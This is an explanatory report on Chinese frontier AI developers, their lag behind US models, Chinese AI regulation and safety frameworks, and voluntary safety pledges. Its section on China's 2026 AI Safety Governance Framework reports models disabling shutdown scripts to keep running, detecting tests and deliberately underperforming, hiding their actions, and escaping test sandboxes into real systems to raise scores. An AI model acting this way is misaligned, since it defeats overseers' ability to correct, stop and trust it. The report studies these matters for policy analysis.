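# Chinese AI companies and international efforts to regulate or slow frontier AI

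## Who the Chinese frontier developers are and what slowing AI would mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest of these models. Their closest competitors are a larger group of Chinese companies and one state-backed Chinese laboratory. Governments, scientists and some of the developers have proposed rules for frontier models, and some want to slow their development. Any worldwide proposal has to cover the Chinese developers and also take into account the Chinese state, which is a separate actor with its own aims.

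Most of these proposals respond to systemic risk, also called frontier risk, which means large-scale harm from advanced models, such as cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, mass manipulation or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down an AI system. It has a special place in talks between rivals because it needs no ill-intentioned user and because a system nobody can steer is of no use even to the country that built it, unlike a cyberweapon, which a government may hope to aim at others.

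### The developers

Eight Chinese developers matter most here. The table's revenue figures are annualised estimates by Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu, which Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

| Developer | Ownership | Main business | Revenue ($bn a year) | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private, with roots in a hedge fund | Paid access to its models; a free chatbot | 1.0 | Yes, its main models |
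| Alibaba | Listed e-commerce and cloud group | Cloud services, including its Qwen models | 2.4 | Many Qwen models; some of the largest stay closed |
| Moonshot AI | Private start-up | Kimi chatbot, paid access, licence fees | 1.0 | Yes, with conditions for large hosting firms |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed company from Tsinghua University | Paid access; earlier, custom systems for state bodies and banks | 1.8 | Yes, most GLM models |
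| MiniMax | Listed company | Companion and video apps, paid access | 0.8 | Most language models |
| Tencent | Listed owner of WeChat | Games, advertising and cloud, with its Hunyuan models inside them | no estimate | Some |
| ByteDance | Private company behind Douyin and TikTok | Advertising, cloud, the Doubao chatbot | 4.0 | Leading models closed, some smaller ones open |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Research | none comparable | Yes, its Intern models |

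In October, Osawa wrote in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoYo were new entrants with their own models.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses, but the start-ups cannot, and their own sales are small. The six companies with revenue estimates together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. These estimates are rough, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) put DeepSeek's revenue at half the figure in the table. Consumer apps attract users more easily than they make money. MiniMax had about 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 but 1.77 million paying ones, and its gross margin on those apps was 4.7 per cent, according to Zhang (张), in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*,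 a Chinese summary of the Epoch study.

Investors cover the shortfall. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to the consultancy Rhodium Group, cited in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). State funds and related institutions supplied roughly a quarter of the year's direct investment in Chinese AI. DeepSeek, which was first funded by Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer, is preparing to list in Shanghai at a reported valuation of $74 billion. A company that has just sold shares on the promise of growth is unlikely to slow down voluntarily, though the same is true of its American rivals.

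The Chinese developers stand out most for regularly releasing open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold everything the model has learned. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer can no longer control its use, see what people ask it, patch it or recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of doing so for Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The two committees campaign against Chinese models, but their point about removing safeguards applies to open weights from any country.

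One release shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model after publishing its weights. On 26 August 2026, Zhipu put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where competing firms host models, and published the weights the same day. Other firms were serving the model within hours. There were twelve of them a day later and twenty-six by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Zhipu. According to Zhang, Zhipu's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent in twenty days, while total use of the model rose. If a regulator had then ordered Zhipu to stop serving the model, the order would have affected less than a quarter of that traffic.

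Observers disagree about why companies give away models that are so expensive to build. The House committees describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. A directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" gives this view some support. The companies' conduct looks more like an ordinary attempt to win customers first and earn revenue later. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but the licence requires firms that host models and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate commercial agreement. Both accounts may be true, since the state can encourage open releases that companies make for their own reasons.

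### How far behind they are

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. On the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in early December 2026 with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47, a gap of 18 points, or 28 per cent of the leader's score. The scores come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), a 2026 essay by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰).

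Epoch AI measures the gap in time instead, by how long ago the leading closed models matched the best open-weight model's current score. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Although this figure compares open models with closed ones, it is a fair stand-in for how far Chinese models trail, because the strongest open models are Chinese. In July, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3 was both the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. A broader estimate from the Washington think tank CNAS is three to twelve months, which Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried in Chinese translation.

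How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading model improves. If the best American model gains one point a month, an 18-point gap is a lag of a year and a half. If it gains three points a month, the same gap is a lag of half a year. So a lag that stays the same in months grows in points whenever progress speeds up.

The choice of tests matters as much. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Qi notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the old version, but still thinks the new tests are fairer because they are closer to long, independent work. Similarly, an earlier American government test placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leaders, and the model did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's technical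 report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so some of the catching up that people noticed in mid-2026 may have been only on public tests.

That helps in interpreting the much smaller gaps reported elsewhere. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had arrived at this figure in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at around 3 per cent in early October. Both figures predate the rebuilt index and the newest American models.

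Within cybersecurity alone, the lag has shifted. In July the American and British governments' testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model withheld from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee drew heavy attention to this report. Epoch AI then ran its own controlled test, in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart,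 Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, and probably by more on long tasks without supervision. Qi's view that the Americans have pulled away again since the summer fits the index, but one change of tests and a few releases are weak evidence of a trend. For systemic risk, the general ranking is less useful than how long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies before anyone can download it, which in this case was about five months.

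### The Chinese bodies that matter

The developers answer to several parts of the state, but they deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It regulates the internet, decides whether a chatbot can be released to the Chinese public, and polices what it tells users. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for growing the industry, and works on technical standards, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in factories. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research programmes and writes rules on research ethics. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at the United Nations and in talks with other governments, but it does not supervise the laboratories, so its spokesperson's statements are not evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba intends. The Ministry of State Security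 is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Its main concerns about AI are espionage, leaked data and foreign interference, and it issues public warnings about them.

The Party leadership, made up of Xi, the Politburo and its Standing Committee, sits above them all. It sets the priorities, which the State Council and the ministries turn into plans and rules. These priorities can conflict. For example, the State Council has called for open-source AI with influence abroad, but the government has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

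The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It covers a model escaping human control or helping to build a weapon, but also stolen data, threats to the state and forbidden political content. English translators have to choose one word, and either choice can mislead. A company that reports heavy spending on AI *anquan* may have spent the money on filtering political answers. When a Party document puts *anquan* first, only the surrounding text can show whether the term includes loss of control.

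### Four meanings of "regulate or slow"

People who agree that AI needs regulating may mean different things. The most familiar kind of regulation covers AI products, with rules on what a service may show its users, how it handles their data, how it labels synthetic images, and who pays when it does harm. Such rules can be strict without affecting how fast AI is developed.

A different kind of demand is to test frontier models before release. The developer or an outside body checks whether a new model could help someone make, say, a biological weapon, and holds the model back if the result is bad enough. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Some developers, in these policies, and some governments also set red lines, which are levels of risk or capability they declare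 off limits. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Testing delays particular models but doesn't limit how quickly developers can produce the next one.

Pacing means limiting the rate at which AI capabilities advance without stopping development. A pacing rule might cap the computing power used for training, or restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Supporters of pacing want the extra time for safety and security research. Under a full halt, developers would stop training more capable models altogether, for a fixed period or until they meet some condition. A company can sincerely support product rules and pre-release tests while opposing both pacing and a halt, so a headline about a Chinese developer that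 "backs AI regulation" doesn't establish whether the company would ever slow down.

If one country decides to slow or halt AI development, that also immediately raises the question of what the other will do. Suppose the American lead is six months and both countries advance at the same speed. If the American companies stopped and the Chinese ones continued, the lead would be gone in six months. If the Americans continued at half speed, it would last a year. An American company that accepts the case for slowing down will therefore ask what Moonshot and DeepSeek are going to do, and the US government will ask on its behalf.

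Today's lag in months is not enough to predict how far China would catch up during an American slowdown, because Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, the use of American models, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue for estimating the gap that would exist if the Americans slowed down, and consider today's lag a poor guide to it. If much of the Chinese advance is derived, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have less to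 copy. If most of it is homegrown, today's lag is a better guide. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried in either case, because Parrack thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times the computing power, not a few months' lead in research.

From Beijing's perspective, a slowdown by Chinese companies alone would widen a gap they are trying to close, and a joint slowdown could keep them in second place. Before giving anything up, each side would also want a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that both countries were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing their own concerns about them. Even if those concerns are sincere, neither country has much reason to slow down while it cannot tell whether the other would.

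## What Chinese law and official frameworks require of AI developers

China has no general AI law. Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's rules for AI developers from hard measures, such as binding regulations, to soft ones, such as voluntary standards. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tests models and reports on AI safety in China. The binding rules deal mostly with what chatbots may tell the Chinese public, while official concern about dangerous capabilities and loss of control appears mainly in non-binding documents.

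### From training to public launch

The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration designed them for services offered to the public, so they contain little about training. They require providers to use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and have consent to use personal information. Separate ethics rules, also from 2023, require organisations that do sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some projects, such as algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous systems for risky settings. None of these rules caps computing power, requires developers to report large training runs to the government, or requires them to check during training whether a model has learned to do things like break into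 computer networks.

Models are tested before launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarises Article 4 of the Measures as requiring a model to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in business, respect individual rights and be adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into 31 risks to test for. The standard is formally only recommended, but it sets out the criteria for the pre-launch assessment, so companies that want to launch a model have good reason to follow it.

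| Group of risks in the standard | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of personal rights | 7 | Privacy, personal information, reputation, likeness |
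| Unreliable service | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specialised uses |

Political and other forbidden content makes up about a quarter of the list, discrimination slightly more, and violations of personal rights, including privacy, slightly less. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control have no category of their own. A question about making a pathogen might fall under terrorism, but even then the test checks only whether the chatbot gives a forbidden answer, not what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards or what it might do on its own.

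The February 2024 version of these requirements called for at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each risk involving forbidden content or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the others. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to pass. The same version told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but these did not become part of the 31 risks.

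The provider also needs documents showing that its training data and annotation complied with the rules and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any general chatbot, Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration with the regulator. Since September 2025 providers have also had to embed hidden labels in the files their models generate and add a visible or audible notice to content that might mislead people. After launch, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

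Later rules mostly address one product or problem at a time. In 2026 China banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but this language is directed at the state and sets no new test for developers. The most recent addition is a set of AI export controls. Concordia AI covered them in its newsletter in October 2026 and did not expect them to end open-weight releases. That month it also covered draft AI laws written by experts rather than the legislature.

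### Models that never reach the Chinese public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model much more capable than its public ones and use it in-house, to write code or speed up research, without registering it or running the 31 tests. This is a large gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, because such a model could do its most important work before any launch.

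The Measures apply less clearly to open weights, because their duties fall on whoever provides a service to the public. Moonshot must register its own chatbot, and a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on Moonshot's weights must register that chatbot too. But posting the weights alone is not obviously a public service, and a European firm that hosts the model for Europeans is outside the Measures. Chinese regulation has also tended to be lenient towards open source. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that counts open-source exemptions among the main features of Chinese AI regulation.

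In practice the gap is narrower than the wording suggests, because a developer that publishes a model's weights and also uses the model in a public chatbot has to test the chatbot anyway. But that test covers the model only with its safeguards still in place.

### The governance frameworks

Official thinking about these dangers is easier to find in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats the yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence over AI policy.

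Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. It also contains principles for grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it, and how capable it is. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grading and the finer classification are most of the changes from the first version. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governance principle, and acknowledged that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

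Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), its drafters included the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, research institutes and companies. The document is therefore better evidence of what the regulator takes seriously than an academic paper would be, but it doesn't show what any particular company does.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three kinds of risk and adds headings for robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools). Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. The framework's list of risks inherent in models includes systems that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators,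 hide their real abilities or refuse instructions.

TC260 illustrates these with cases reported in the industry. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. American and British safety researchers worry about the same behaviors, which TC260 presents as having already occurred.

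The committee also acknowledges that open weights have drawbacks, including that users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies others hold. But it criticizes closed models too, because outsiders can hardly audit their safety rules.

But the same catalogue uses *anquan* broadly. It lists deceptive models alongside illegal output, biased training data and the export controls of "certain countries", which TC260 classes as a supply-chain risk because they can cut off chips and software. The opening principles also make promoting AI innovation and development the first priority. Read alone, the passages on loss of control make the regulator seem much closer to favouring a slowdown than it is.

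None of this has the force of law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark for companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carried excerpts from the interview. In the longer Chinese version, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer remarked that the framework draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models. These limits are advisory until a regulator enforces them.

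Some of the advice will probably become standards. AI Safety in China described an official report on agent safety that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The report focuses on everyday failures such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, conceded in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that compliance testing still had gaps. Wang said there was no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a state research institute for cyberspace, described an assessment system that combines companies' own tests with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

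The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tests AI models for safety. Its safety benchmark includes topics such as "Appeal for power", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only how often models made things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In November 2025 the institute published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. The evaluation measured, among other things, how often a non-professional could obtain complete attack code. This tests a dangerous capability, but developers do not have to pass it to launch a model.

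### Emergency planning

China's leaders have also begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI at a study session of the Politburo. That September TC260 issued guidelines for generative AI services, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Like the framework, they are guidance. They follow the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law:

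- prevention and preparedness
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Zhang and colleagues, whose universities include Tsinghua, Fudan, Tongji and Oxford, propose using frontier safety policies for the first two phases, preparation and monitoring. A developer would set its thresholds and the safeguards for each in advance, then test its models at set intervals. If a model turned out to be critically dangerous, the developer would restrict access to it, and the firms supplying the developer's computing power could suspend the hardware. Recovery would mean investigating what went wrong without looking for someone to punish, and rehearsing for future incidents.

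The proposal would add a frontier safety policy to the documents that providers must submit under the existing registration process. The policy would include several thresholds above the abilities of the provider's current model. Regulators could prescribe these thresholds or let each company choose its own. The required tests would also cover catastrophic risks, perhaps using the suite that Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

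This is an academic proposal, not Chinese law, but it is practical because it relies on a registration system that companies already use. Zhang and colleagues admit that such policies work only for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that companies testing themselves may report too little. A more basic difficulty is that companies register models at public launch. Unless the government also widened the scope of the rules, a model kept inside the company would avoid the new tests as it does the present ones.

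Chinese authorities can act quickly without thresholds when the harm is familiar. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. The authorities would find it much harder to notice a model secretly helping someone design a pathogen.

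Pre-set thresholds also have support outside this group, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. The report comes from a programme at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the internet regulator. Its co-leads include Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the writing group came from Chinese universities and Zeng's institute, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The report is a scholarly assessment and does not commit MiniMax or any of the other institutions.

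The group considers crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing current risks. It thinks the conditions that might lead to a catastrophe are poorly understood, but where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. The group also assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found most of them stronger on institutions than on technical testing, verification and accountability, so China's shortage of technical tests is a common problem. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

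### More regulation, or regulation of different risks

Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, has argued that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States must do the same. The interview in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* covers two of the rules that support this view: mandatory testing before deployment and the labelling of AI content. China also adopted binding AI rules before any other country and has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Chinese regulators have more power to keep an AI product off the market than regulators in California or New York.

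Zhang and colleagues judge that China's present measures mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They cite similar conclusions from one group that found content safety to be the common theme of Chinese AI regulation, and from an Asia Society analysis that places control of information at the top of the government's unstated ranking of risks.

The contrast is clearest beside the two American state laws on frontier AI.

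| | China's Interim Measures and testing standard | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures or Act in force from | August 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Applies to | Generative AI services for the public | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Main duty | Test and register before launch | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
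| Main risks | Forbidden content, discrimination, personal and commercial rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, models evading control | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| State approval before launch | Yes, for services that can sway opinion | No | No |
| Urgent reports | Illegal content | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours for safety incidents |

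SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the Interim Measures do not require. However, neither American law requires a company to pass a test. A developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds and must then follow them. Fines reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York, which are small sums for a company like OpenAI.

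The American state laws put fairly light duties on developers for the risks most relevant to a slowdown, while China puts heavier duties on them for other risks. This contrast holds for binding law but has become less accurate for official opinion, since TC260 now describes deceptive models and recursive self-improvement in terms that could appear in an American company's safety policy. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between the Chinese government and the head of Anthropic than people might assume, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a shift during 2026 from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, but doubts that either government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

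Under current rules, the Cyberspace Administration could refuse to register DeepSeek's next chatbot because of its answers about Chinese politics. It has no comparable rule for refusing a model that is too capable at designing pathogens, or for finding out about such a model if DeepSeek doesn't release it.

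## Voluntary commitments and China's AI safety association

Chinese AI developers have made voluntary safety commitments in two documents. Three developers joined an international pledge that began in Seoul in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge at the end of that year. The two pledges overlap considerably, but only the Seoul pledge includes a promise to stop if a model is too dangerous.

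### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but only one Chinese company, Zhipu. The UK government's press release highlighted the signatures from China and the United Arab Emirates. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks those companies may have stayed away for reasons other than lack of interest.

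AGORA's archive of AI policy documents includes the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, monitor how close its models come to them, and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk back below the threshold.

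That last promise matters more for slowing AI than anything else in either pledge. It covers development as well as release, so a company that kept it would halt work on a model it could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors were doing. But each company chooses its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached one, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The text specifies no auditor or penalty, and companies need only explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in outside scrutiny.

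The only deadline required every signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and the start-up 01.AI, signed around the time of that summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The UK government updated its list of signatories, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described the rise from one Chinese company to three as a significant increase in participation.

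*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a later article by the same writers as the Carnegie study, reported that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. It described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

The companies that did publish frameworks often promised little in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited five American developers with fuller frameworks.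 It still found that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions.

Even a weak framework, though, lets outsiders notice changes in a company's commitments that they could miss if it published nothing. Because earlier versions were public, Stelling and colleagues could show that some companies had softened their commitments over time.

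### The Chinese commitments

The domestic pledge dates from 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised it. AIIA works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry-linked institute that tests Chinese models for safety.

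AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has the English text and lists the 17 companies that signed by their registered names, so two of the most important are easy to miss. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, and Beijing Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business. Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and two state telecoms groups also signed. Moonshot, whose Kimi models have since become the strongest in China, did not.

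Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are closely similar and share some identical phrases. They look less similar when compared item by item.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | By the company and by outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By specialist teams, before each release or update |
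| Priorities in testing | Severe risks | Reasoning and reliability, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk the company would find intolerable | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| If a model reaches the limit | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy the model | No provision |
| Transparency | A published framework by February 2025, then public updates | Disclosure of safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
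| Open weights | No provision | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Data encryption, defence against poisoned data, penetration tests, emergency response |
| Outside checks | At the company's discretion | "Oversight of all stakeholders" |

The Chinese signatories' "baselines" are the nearest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds, but they are much looser. The Chinese phrase means baselines that suit actual needs. The baselines are not tied to severe harm, and companies have not promised any particular action if a model falls below its baseline. Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI, a few years after a crackdown on technology companies had damaged confidence.

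The Chinese text is stronger in other respects. Its security provisions are more detailed, and it at least mentions open releases, which the Seoul text does not. A developer could follow the Seoul provisions on guarding unreleased weights and still publish those weights, provided its own risk assessment allowed it. Neither text mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can address these threats in the frameworks they write under the Seoul system, but the AIIA pledge does not require a framework.

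Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese pledge also has an organisation to follow it up. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including how they had set up their safety teams and what data they used to evaluate models. According to Concordia AI, the request referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies and encouraged companies to share their own risk assessment methods. The request fell well short of an inspection, but the text of the Seoul commitments does not provide for a similar request to Zhipu.

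In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA opened a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies used to meet the commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the summaries as fairly generic, with little detail on what any individual company did. For instance, they showed that signatories had safety teams, but not whether a given team had ever delayed a product.

An updated version of the pledge appeared at the same time, and CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains it in both languages. The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth now covers assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", and a new seventh covers public education and international exchanges on safety. Concordia AI saw slightly more emphasis on frontier risks but noted that the text still does not define them.

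The revision also removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements," which the 2024 version had asked companies to study in AI agents and robots. It was that version's only reference to anything like loss of control. The new wording on frontier risks is about misuse by people. The drafters may simply have been tidying up a long sentence, but the new text is weaker on loss of control, the risk that rival governments have most reason to discuss, even though its sponsors presented it as stronger on frontier safety.

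Five companies joined the pledge in 2025, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, so the pledge gained no other leading model developer. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek had backed out. Concordia AI counts the five companies as additions to the original 17, and the published text of the new version does not list signatories.

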